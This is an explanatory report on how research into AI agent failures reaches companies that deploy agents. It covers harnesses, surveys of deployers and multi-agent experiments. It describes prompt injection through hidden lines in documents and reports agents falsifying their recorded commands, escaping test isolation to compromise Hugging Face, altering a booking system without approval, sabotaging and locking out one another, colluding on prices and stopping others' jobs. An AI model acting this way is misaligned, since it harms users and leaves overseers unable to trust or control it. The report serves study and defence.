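# How research on AI agent failures reaches the companies that deploy agents

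## Agents, their failures, and the people who study and deploy them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a web browser, and acting on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which replies with text and leaves the user to act on it, an agent can send an email, change a record or submit a form itself, and a mistake in an early step can carry through to later ones. Researchers study how agents fail, often in experiments that no company would want to run on its own customers. Companies that deploy agents need these findings, but they operate under very different conditions from researchers.

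In this report, the developer trains the model, and the deployer puts an agent that runs on it to work. One company can do both. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI train models and also sell coding agents that use them.

### An agent that prepares insurance approvals

Before some treatments, a clinician must get approval from the patient's insurer, which means assembling records and matching them to the policy's rules. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed a team whose agent automates this work to assist nurses. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. It completes each stage on its own, but the team set the sequence and the goals in advance. A language model scores the confidence of each answer, experts review doubtful cases, and people also check a random sample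 of the confident ones.

Not everyone would call the insurance system an agent. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for systems that adapt their decisions as they go, and call a predefined chain of model calls a "workflow". The insurance system has features of both. Using "agent" more loosely does little harm here, since Reid and colleagues note that workflows share some of the same failures, such as errors that cascade from one stage to the next.

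A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, the harness, turns that text into actions and supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and permissions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the part that determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run may stop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight components: planning, memory, tools, standing instructions, the sandbox, permissions, checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and time limits. In the insurance case, the standing instructions might require the model to cite a policy clause for each conclusion, and the tools might let it search patient records but not edit them.

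A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Permissions determine which actions inside those limits go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which the harness blocks. Gertler and colleagues list sandbox and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. An insurance agent could overwrite the only copy of a nurse's notes without leaving its sandbox, if its permissions allowed it. A rule that a nurse must approve every submission gives no protection once a process has broken out of the sandbox and can reach other systems directly.

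When a company sets such limits before launch, they are called deployment constraints. They restrict what an agent may access, do or finish without a person. Other examples are a read-only mode and a cap on the number of steps.

Each run leaves a trace, the full record of what the agent read, wrote and did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An insurance agent could also report a submission that never reached the insurer. The trace itself can be inaccurate. Gertler and colleagues cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined,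 so that the recorded commands differed from the ones they had run.

Several agents that work on one task or share one environment form a multi-agent system. A company might give each stage of the insurance work to a separate agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a system of safe agents is not necessarily safe, because an agent typically accepts another's output without questioning it as a human colleague might. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5 thousand units on a chart as 105 thousand, and a purchasing agent places rush orders for material based on that figure.

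### Three kinds of failure

A failure mode is a recurring way in which agents go wrong, described so that others can recognise it. It is narrower than a risk. Reid and colleagues, who follow the risk-management standard ISO 31000, treat the failure mode as the answer to "What could happen?" and the risk as that answer plus its likelihood and the severity of its consequences. An agent that misreads a policy has the same failure mode in a trial on ten old files as in a hospital with thousands of patients, but the risk is different.

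The simplest kind of failure is when an agent does its task badly. The insurance agent might apply last year's policy rules, or overlook the one test result that shows why a patient needs the treatment. Reid and colleagues describe several ways such errors differ from human ones. An agent that does a hard task well may still fail at a similar but easier one, a small change in wording can alter the result, performance can degrade as a run gets longer, and identical inputs can produce different outputs.

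Pan and colleagues adopt the engineering definition of reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. This probability falls quickly as an agent handles more tasks. If each trial succeeds with probability p, and the trials are independent, all k trials succeed with probability p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Even an insurance agent with a 99% chance of handling each request correctly would have only about a 37% chance of handling a hundred requests without an error.

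An agent can also do something nobody asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo that. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats this sort of behaviour as a security matter. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers models that exploit loopholes in their goals or pursue misaligned objectives even though nobody has tampered with them. An AI agent with the goal of getting insurance requests approved might reword a clinician's note until it met the insurer's criteria, and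 it would look successful if measured by approvals.

Users sometimes welcome behaviour they did not request, which makes this kind of failure hard to define. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model's solution failed the test as written but served the user better.

Other failures begin when an outsider misdirects the agent. A common method is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. The insurance agent reads documents from many sources, and a line hidden in a referral letter could direct it to copy the patient's record to an outside address. The harness is part of the weakness because it feeds outside documents to the model alongside its instructions. Gertler and colleagues cite a vulnerability in a connection between the coding tool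 Cursor and the database service Supabase. The agent treated text from users like trusted commands, so a user could trigger database operations that only the agent had permission to run. Outsiders can also interfere before the agent runs, and NIST's notice includes poisoned training data and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model.

Any of these failures could lead to the same visible result, such as approval of a treatment that the policy excludes, but they need different remedies. Closer review by a nurse may catch a misread policy. Removing write access to clinical notes prevents the rewording. To guard against the hidden line in the letter, the company needs some way to stop documents from triggering actions. A deployer needs the trace to choose among these remedies, because a report of wrong approvals alone doesn't show which failure occurred.

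### Why experimenters loosen restrictions and deployers tighten them

Experimenters are looking for failures, so they add agents, steps and permissions until something breaks. Rare failures are more likely to show up in larger experiments. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 runs and about a 95% chance in 3,000. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong, and wider permissions let it fail in more ways.

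Safeguards would also hide the behaviour under study. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran its cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its deployed products have, to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they would need in deployment. Testing this way has risks. In the July 2026 incident, without any human directing them to, agents in those tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

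A deployer's agents deal with patients, customers or staff, so the deployer lowers the same settings until the remaining failures are tolerable. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, relays that report's conclusion that no combination of current methods removes failures entirely, and its warning that people have less opportunity to step in before an agent's failure does harm. Restrictions can also make an agent less useful. A sandbox that cuts the insurance agent off from the web may also cut it off from the insurer's latest policy documents. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how much failure to accept in exchange for a more useful agent, since that depends on the use and on the organisation's appetite for risk.

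Both approaches are reasonable. Experimenters would see few failures and learn little if they worked under a deployer's limits. The looser limits of an experiment would expose a deployer's patients to failures whose frequency nobody yet knows. Pan and colleagues found this difference in their survey, where experimental systems ran for more steps than deployed ones before a person intervened.

A deployer therefore needs to know more than the failure mode before acting. A finding is a result about a failure mode together with the conditions in which someone observed it, including the model, the harness, the task and the permissions. Changing only the harness can change the result considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. The counts are small and the comparison did not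 equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. In a more persuasive, controlled comparison on 169 tasks, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the model held fixed.

Those figures concern ability, but the harness also affects safety. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure. It found that the model's tendency to do so could be more than 100 times lower under the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of its ChatGPT product. Gertler and colleagues rightly caution that this is a developer's own preliminary result on one evaluation and should not be treated as a general multiplier.

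Deployment can also make a failure more likely, because it introduces things the experiment may have lacked, such as letters from strangers, confidential records and staff who approve requests in a hurry. Updates change the system again, and Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update. A finding about agents that coordinate through shared storage may matter little for an AI insurance agent that works alone, but a finding about instructions hidden in documents is more relevant because the agent reads documents all day.

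### From a failure to a constraint and back

Six steps connect an experiment with a change in how a company runs its agent. Prompt injection in the insurance case can illustrate them.

1. Find the failure. Researchers hide instructions in documents, run an agent on them many times, and record how often it complies and under what conditions.
2. Pass it on. The finding needs a channel, meaning a route from those who made it to those who deploy agents. This may be a published paper, a conversation inside one company or a government's guidance. In the gym case, ASD published its notice a day after the press report and linked the incident to risks already set out in ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents.
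3. Judge whether it applies. The insurance company asks whether its agent reads text that outsiders write, and what the agent could do if it complied. NIST acknowledges that not every threat applies to every agent system, and asks industry how one might assess a particular system.
4. Build a constraint. The company might block all outgoing messages except those to the insurer, and require a nurse to confirm each submission.
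5. Test it. The company runs the restricted agent on files with hidden instructions and also on ordinary files, because a constraint that stops legitimate requests has failed in a different way. For a first set of tests, Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.
6. Report back. The company tells the researchers or the developer whether the failure occurred in practice and whether the constraint held.

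Failures are harder to report back for some agents than for others. A coding agent's mistakes often show up within minutes, when the program does not compile or a test fails. Pan and colleagues found that feedback on the insurance agent comes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. By then the company may have changed the model or the harness, so the trace that would explain the error would come from a system it no longer runs.

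## Finding failures by running more agents with fewer restrictions

Researchers avoid the insurance company's long wait for feedback by running agents on tasks with known answers and keeping every trace. Much of their recent work is on multi-agent systems.

### Reading traces to name failures

ChatDev is a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied ChatDev and six other open-source systems and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The systems faced different tasks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. They also ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since surpassed. The study's list of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has remained more useful than the rates, and researchers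 at Google later used it to classify errors in their own experiments.

Six experts built the list from 150 traces of five of the systems. They used grounded theory, a social science method that draws categories from the material rather than from a prior hypothesis. An expert writes a short label for each problem in a trace, compares it with earlier labels, and merges those that describe the same behaviour. The experts stop when further traces show nothing new. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Even if only one expert read each trace, covering every line in 20 hours per expert would require reading about five lines a second, so the experts probably skimmed long stretches.

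Three experts then tested whether the labels meant the same thing to different people. They separately labelled five traces, discussed where they differed and revised the definitions. After three such rounds, with 15 traces in all, their agreement reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If two experts each marked a failure mode in 10% of traces at random, they would agree on 82% of traces (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly because both left it unmarked. A kappa of 0.88 would then require agreement on about 98% of traces. That is a high score, but it comes from a small sample and from people who had just settled the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the list.

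The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups. The shares come from 1,642 traces.

| Group | Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the requirements of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when the task is finished | 12.4% |
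| Between agents | Restarts the conversation for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Proceeds on a wrong assumption without asking | 6.8% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignores what another agent has contributed | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Checking the work | Stops too early | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing, or only part of the result | 8.2% |
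| | Checks the result incorrectly | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so each is a percentage of the labelled failures, not of the runs. Several of these failures can happen with only one agent. In the most common failure in the middle group, an agent's action doesn't match its reasoning, which could also happen with an insurance agent working alone.

Labelling every trace by hand would have taken too long, so Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions, some labelled examples and a trace, and asked which failure modes had occurred. Its answers matched the experts' 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The 94% overstates how well the model finds failures, because most failure modes are absent from most traces, and a model that reported few failures would still agree with the experts most of the time. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and the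 experts had marked 83% of the failures that it reported. The labelling cost an average of about $1.80 per trace. Most of the labels behind the shares in the table therefore came from the model. They are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to rank failures with shares as close as 8.2% and 9.1%.

The researchers also tried to repair two of the systems. In some ChatDev traces, a junior agent ended a discussion before it had settled the requirements with the agent acting as chief executive. New role instructions let only the senior agent end a discussion, which raised the number of working programs from 8 to 11 out of 32. A second repair sent the program back for revision until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review, which raised the number to 13. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems where ChatDev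 already scored 89.6%, the better of the two repairs added about two percentage points.

The other system solved mathematics problems. Giving it clearer instructions and a verification step raised its accuracy by about five points with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Splitting the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier helped with GPT-4o but made no significant difference with GPT-4. Cemri and colleagues concluded that such repairs help but are not enough. That is fair, since the best version of ChatDev still failed on 19 of 32 fairly simple programs.

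### Comparing teams with single agents on equal budgets

A trace of a failed team does not reveal whether one agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two directly. The revised version of their study covers 260 configurations. Each combines one of nine models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and one of five arrangements:

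- **Single agent.** One agent does the whole task.
- **Independent.** Several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator, which is an agent that directs the others, divides up the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralised.** The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also send one another some messages directly.

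Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per attempt. Without an equal budget, a team might do better simply because it used more computing. But the members of a team had to share a budget that a single agent had to itself, so a company that pays for a full budget for every agent might see better results from teams.

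Teams helped most with financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9% of those tasks and a centralised team on 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. The work is easy to divide because one agent can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations.

Planning in the game Minecraft had the opposite result. The single agent succeeded on 56.8% of tasks, and every team did worse, with relative losses from 39% for the hybrid team to 70% for the independent one. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed one, and spent much of its budget on messages. On the other four benchmarks, the effects ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain. The average effect across all six was −0.3%.

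Kim and colleagues also measured how far each arrangement multiplies errors. They used two measures, which differ greatly in size. The task-level measure divides the team's error rate by the single agent's:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

P is the share of tasks completed. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the single agent completed 46.6% of tasks and independent teams completed 37.0%, so the teams failed about 1.18 times as often (0.630 / 0.534). This ratio typically ranged from 1.1 to 1.3.

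The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. A single agent scores 1, a centralised team 4.4, a hybrid team 5.1, a decentralised team 7.8 and an independent team 17.2. The proposed explanation for the independent team's score is that nobody checks the agents' work, so each mistake passes straight into the combined answer, whereas an orchestrator can catch some mistakes first. A score of 17.2 does not mean that 17.2 times as many tasks failed. The single agent already failed on 53% of tasks, so the failure rate could not even double.

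There are other reasons to be cautious about the trace-level figure. Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among independent agents, which never communicate, so it is unclear what the extra work consists of. They also used a single value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. In their statistical analysis, error amplification had no significant effect on success once they controlled for other measures of coordination.

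That analysis is a regression that predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. It explained about 37% of the variation among configurations held out from fitting (R² = 0.373), or 41% with a capability score based on agent tasks. A simpler version with only capability and the number of tools and agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added little. The full regression was more useful for ranking, as it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

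The most practical result is that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether extra agents would help in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. The regression supports the rule less firmly. The term that directly tests whether extra agents help less when the single agent is already good was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. The rule is still easy to apply, since a company only has to test one agent before it builds a team.

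Team size also matters. The number of turns (exchanges in which an agent reasons and responds) grew faster than the number of agents, roughly in proportion to (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, so going from three agents to six almost triples the turns. Kim and colleagues inferred that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason well.

This limit is not universal. In a separate test with up to nine agents, the same researchers found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building apps used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, although using fewer tokens does not necessarily produce better apps. OpenAI used a far larger group of agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

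### Leaving agents to organise themselves

Kim and colleagues decided in advance who could communicate with whom. The experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) let the agents decide more of this themselves. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. Each agent had its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for the more usual method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

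Much of that gap comes from unequal conditions. The group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents 6.5 million. The group could also search anywhere, and roughly half of its findings lay outside the core code, where the independent agents had to concentrate. Within the core code, Anthropic judged that the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per vulnerability. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, gives the same interpretation but adds that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination. The methods found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, which is a good reason to use both.

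Agents building software together depend on one another's work, unlike agents hunting for bugs, so Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were poor, and it made little difference whether the instructions assigned roles or put one agent in charge. But the groups handled shared code differently. Agents on older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents got most of their changes accepted while working on the same files, a difference that a count of accepted changes alone would not have shown.

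Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name. That is harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. When agents had to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they sent requests so often that in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million.

Another experiment placed three to eight agents in a market as sellers with identical costs, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too. But ordinary competition can also produce matching prices, and telling the two apart would require comparing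 the prices with the sellers' costs. If it is collusion, blocking private messages would not be enough to prevent it.

Groups of agents can also settle on a wrong answer that one well-informed agent would avoid. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other was better were divided among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups on the other models chose correctly in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

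Telling agents to trust their colleagues more would improve this result but worsen the result of a related test, and telling them to trust less would do the opposite. In the related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

The most severe failures came from incompatible instructions. Anthropic based this experiment on behaviour it had seen in a real deployment. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as deliberately obstructive and began sabotaging one another's work. Many runs ended when one agent locked the others out. In other runs, all but one agent gave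 up, or the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, agreed a truce and asked for a person to decide.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Across 120 runs each, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Greater capability did not reliably prevent harm, because some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had shut out the others. A deployer who looked only at the final state would miss this. Agents could shut each other out because they had administrator permissions on the shared machine, which a deployer can withhold.

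### Giving each person a separate agent

No compromise could have satisfied all three instructions in that conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a milder situation, in which people's requests compete for a shared resource but a good solution exists. It compared teams of agents, one for each person, with a single coordinator agent that served everyone. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, and normally ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. On average, the teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments, but the reasons differed between environments, and a fix that worked in one could be useless in another.

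In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight, but it is too small to cover every job. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Without messages between agents, they achieved only 7%. Many agents did nothing, especially in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues remedied this by adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. When they told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but the largest teams did not.

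The same environment shows why a group's total score can mislead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a company that judged its agents by total output would be rewarding conduct that the jobs' owners would object to.

The second environment is a queue of software changes that cannot all go through before a release deadline. Opus 5 teams delivered 81% of the best achievable value and the coordinator 92%. The agents mainly lacked shared priorities. They reached 97% once they knew the release manager's priorities, had a lead and dropped the lowest-priority item at the start. Opus 5 agents did about as well without the lead, so the shared priorities seem to have mattered more than having a lead. This result comes from only three scenarios,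 with five runs of each.

The third environment is a fully booked clinic. To see an urgent patient the same day, an agent has to give them a routine patient's slot and rebook the routine patient. Opus 5 teams did both in 70.5% of cases, and the coordinator did in 84.3%. In some scenarios, the facts about a patient came in over several calls. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, so partial knowledge doesn't seem to explain most of those failures. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

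More communication did not help in the clinic. Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another did better than those whose agents could (81.0% against 69.5% on comparable runs), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Plain instructions helped far more. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to give urgent patients a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to book before the call ended. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates exceed the coordinator's, but the researchers tested the instructions only on teams, and a coordinator might have improved with them too.

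Instructions were much less effective in the fourth environment, where personal assistants place a group food order or make a shared booking. One user makes a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did, largely because of timing. In at least 94% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent responsible for it, but the agent had that message in its context when it ordered or booked in only 47% to 67% of them. House rules against checking out early or overriding others helped Claude teams, but they still did much worse than the coordinator.

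A software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages worked better. Paliskara and colleagues tested it on runs that had failed before. With the check, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when the runs were simply repeated. The check therefore added about 28 percentage points for Opus 5, and about 32 for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead agent check out, which is similar to the fix that had worked for the shared budget, did no better than repeating the runs.

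The difference between the clinic and the group order can help deployers decide whether to fix a failure with an instruction or a change to the harness. The clinic agents mostly had the information they needed but lacked a clear rule about what to do with it, so an instruction was enough. The booking agents acted before the information reached them. An instruction can't make an agent use a message it hasn't received, so the harness had to make the agent wait.

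### What each method can establish

Labelled traces give a company names for the problems it sees and a rough idea of what to look for first, but they do not establish what made a run fail. Cemri and colleagues also found failure modes in successful runs, where incomplete or incorrect checks were common. In MetaGPT, another system that imitates a software company, agents disobeyed the task's requirements at a higher rate in successful runs (33.3%) than in failed ones (16.7%). The method also needs full traces, so the researchers had to leave out Manus, a commercial agent whose maker does not provide them. The same would be true of any deployed agent whose traces stay private.

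A controlled comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else the same, so a difference in results can be attributed to that change. The results are harder to apply to a new task. Kim and colleagues could rank arrangements within the kinds of task they had studied, but they had trouble predicting actual success rates on a benchmark that was not used to fit their regression. Their software and command-line benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. An insurance company could use the same design to compare one agent with three on its own old files, but it should not expect the same percentages.

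Open-ended simulation is most useful for finding failures that nobody thought to list. One run can prove that agents are able to flood a shared system with requests, but a company cannot learn from it how often its own agents would do so. Anthropic expects agents outside the lab to behave less alike than its own did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

*Worse Together* combines a simulation with a controlled comparison and then tests repairs, which makes it the most useful of these studies for someone choosing a constraint. But Paliskara and colleagues wrote its artificial scenarios with the help of language models and deliberately made resources scarce, so the failure rates are not estimates of how often agents would fail in real clinics or group orders. They scored outcomes mechanically, but used Claude models to judge whether agents had obtained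 consent or invented claims, and did not check those judgements against people's.

They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, so others can test their own agents. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, which they say most researchers cannot yet afford. The Cooperative AI Foundation says current evaluations fail to measure what agents can do, or tend to do, in groups, and this cost may be part of the reason.

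## What teams restrict before an agent goes live

Deployers rarely test on the scale of these experiments, and many have no set of test tasks for their own work. They rely instead on limiting what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of these limits, based on an online survey and interviews with 20 teams, including the insurance team. They collected their data between April and November 2025, before a year of rapid change in the models.

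### A study of agents in use

Fourteen of the interviewed teams had an agent in full production and six were running a pilot. Of the 306 survey responses, 86 were about systems in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, so many figures are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Practice | How common | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can take at most ten steps before a person must act | 68% | 60 survey answers |
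| The agent can take at most four steps before a person must act | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People check the agent's work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| The team set the sequence of work in advance | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| The team has no benchmark for its agent | 15 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent can read but not change anything | 6 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent works in a sandbox or simulation | 3 of 20 | Interviews |
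| The agent reaches production tools only through a wrapper | 1 of 20 | Interviews |
| The agent has the same permissions as its user | 1 of 20 | Interviews |

The last four rows count teams that described the practice as a security measure, so other teams may use it too.

Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their professional networks and technical events, and they advertised the survey at a Berkeley summit on agents, through an online course and on social media, so the samples were far from random. Even with random sampling, the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and the 74% about 15. The two samples also differ, since about half of the surveyed systems served the company's own staff, while 15 of the 20 interviewed teams served outside businesses.

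Pan and colleagues therefore offer their figures as evidence of how leading teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They also studied only agents that had reached users, with no comparison group of restricted agents that failed, so they can't show that the restrictions helped the agents succeed.

### How the restrictions work

A step limit pauses an agent after a set number of actions until a person responds. This limits how far an error can spread before somebody sees it. Small risks add up over many steps. An agent with an independent 2% chance of error at each step has an 18% chance of at least one error within ten steps and a 64% chance within 50. Teams that cap steps or model calls typically choose the number by rule of thumb.

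In a fixed workflow, like the insurance team's, the model decides only how to complete each stage. Some of these workflows have more than 20 stages. Only one interviewed team let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and works only in a sandbox with strict automated tests.

Read-only access lets an agent look things up without changing them. One team's agent investigates faults in live software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan. Engineers then decide whether to carry out the plan, so a wrong diagnosis wastes their time but cannot break anything by itself.

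Agents that have to make changes to be useful can make them in a sandbox, which is a copy of the real system. One code-migration agent edits and tests code in a mirrored environment, and its changes reach the real system only after they pass software checks. The protection depends on how well those checks catch errors, so sandboxing suits programming better than work such as customer support, where few automatic tests exist.

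A wrapper is a set of functions that a team writes around its production tools. The agent can call these functions but cannot see or use the tools behind them. For example, a team might write a function that fetches the last hour of logs from one service, so the agent never needs an account on the server.

Mirrored permissions give the agent the same access as the person using it, so an employee can't use the agent to open files they aren't allowed to see. The one team that described this approach found it difficult, because agents can get around the settings when a tool and a document have conflicting permissions. Even when it works, the agent can delete records if its user can.

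Many teams first launch an agent inside the company, where colleagues can correct it and mistakes do less harm. Agents that serve outsiders usually have tighter limits. Teams may restrict them to particular document stores, require a person's approval at critical steps, or fix the order of their actions. These agents also tend to have long system prompts, which grow as teams add rules and exceptions. About one in eight of the surveyed systems had a prompt of more than 10,000 tokens.

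The survey asked which methods gave a team confidence in its agent's output, and respondents could choose several. The 74% figure for human checking therefore counts teams that use people somewhere in their checking. It does not measure the share of outputs that a person sees. About half of the respondents also used a language model as a judge, but every interviewed team that did so paired it with human review.

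Human review is practical partly because the work is seldom urgent. Two thirds of the surveyed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than a person.

The 15 teams without a benchmark instead compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in production. Building a benchmark can be slow, and two teams in specialised fields spent months gathering and labelling data. A team that can't measure its agent's failure rate before launch has a strong reason to limit the damage each failure can cause.

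Practitioners described similar habits in conference talks from roughly the same period. In *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype*, Su, Esposito and colleagues (2026) analysed 138 of 234 recorded talks given between September 2024 and September 2025. A language model extracted the main points from each transcript, and the researchers kept those that at least two of three other models confirmed. Speakers described starting with simple tasks, widening an agent's autonomy gradually, and adding agents only when they could measure a gain. They used tightly controlled workflows for end-to-end automation and gave more freedom to interactive assistants with well-bounded tasks. Conference speakers have reason to present their projects favourably, and neither study shows whether research prompted these habits.

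### Why unreliable agents reach production

In the survey, 11 of 29 respondents ranked core technical performance, a category that includes reliability, as their biggest challenge. Pan and colleagues find it paradoxical that agents are in production while their main problem remains unsolved. They attribute this to teams restricting the agent and its environment until failures do little harm.

An agent that misdiagnoses one server fault in ten could take a working service offline if it can restart servers itself. If it can only write reports, the same mistake costs an engineer a few minutes, so a company might accept the agent only with that restriction. Restrictions can also make an agent more reliable. An agent that answers from one approved document store has fewer ways to go wrong than one that searches the whole web.

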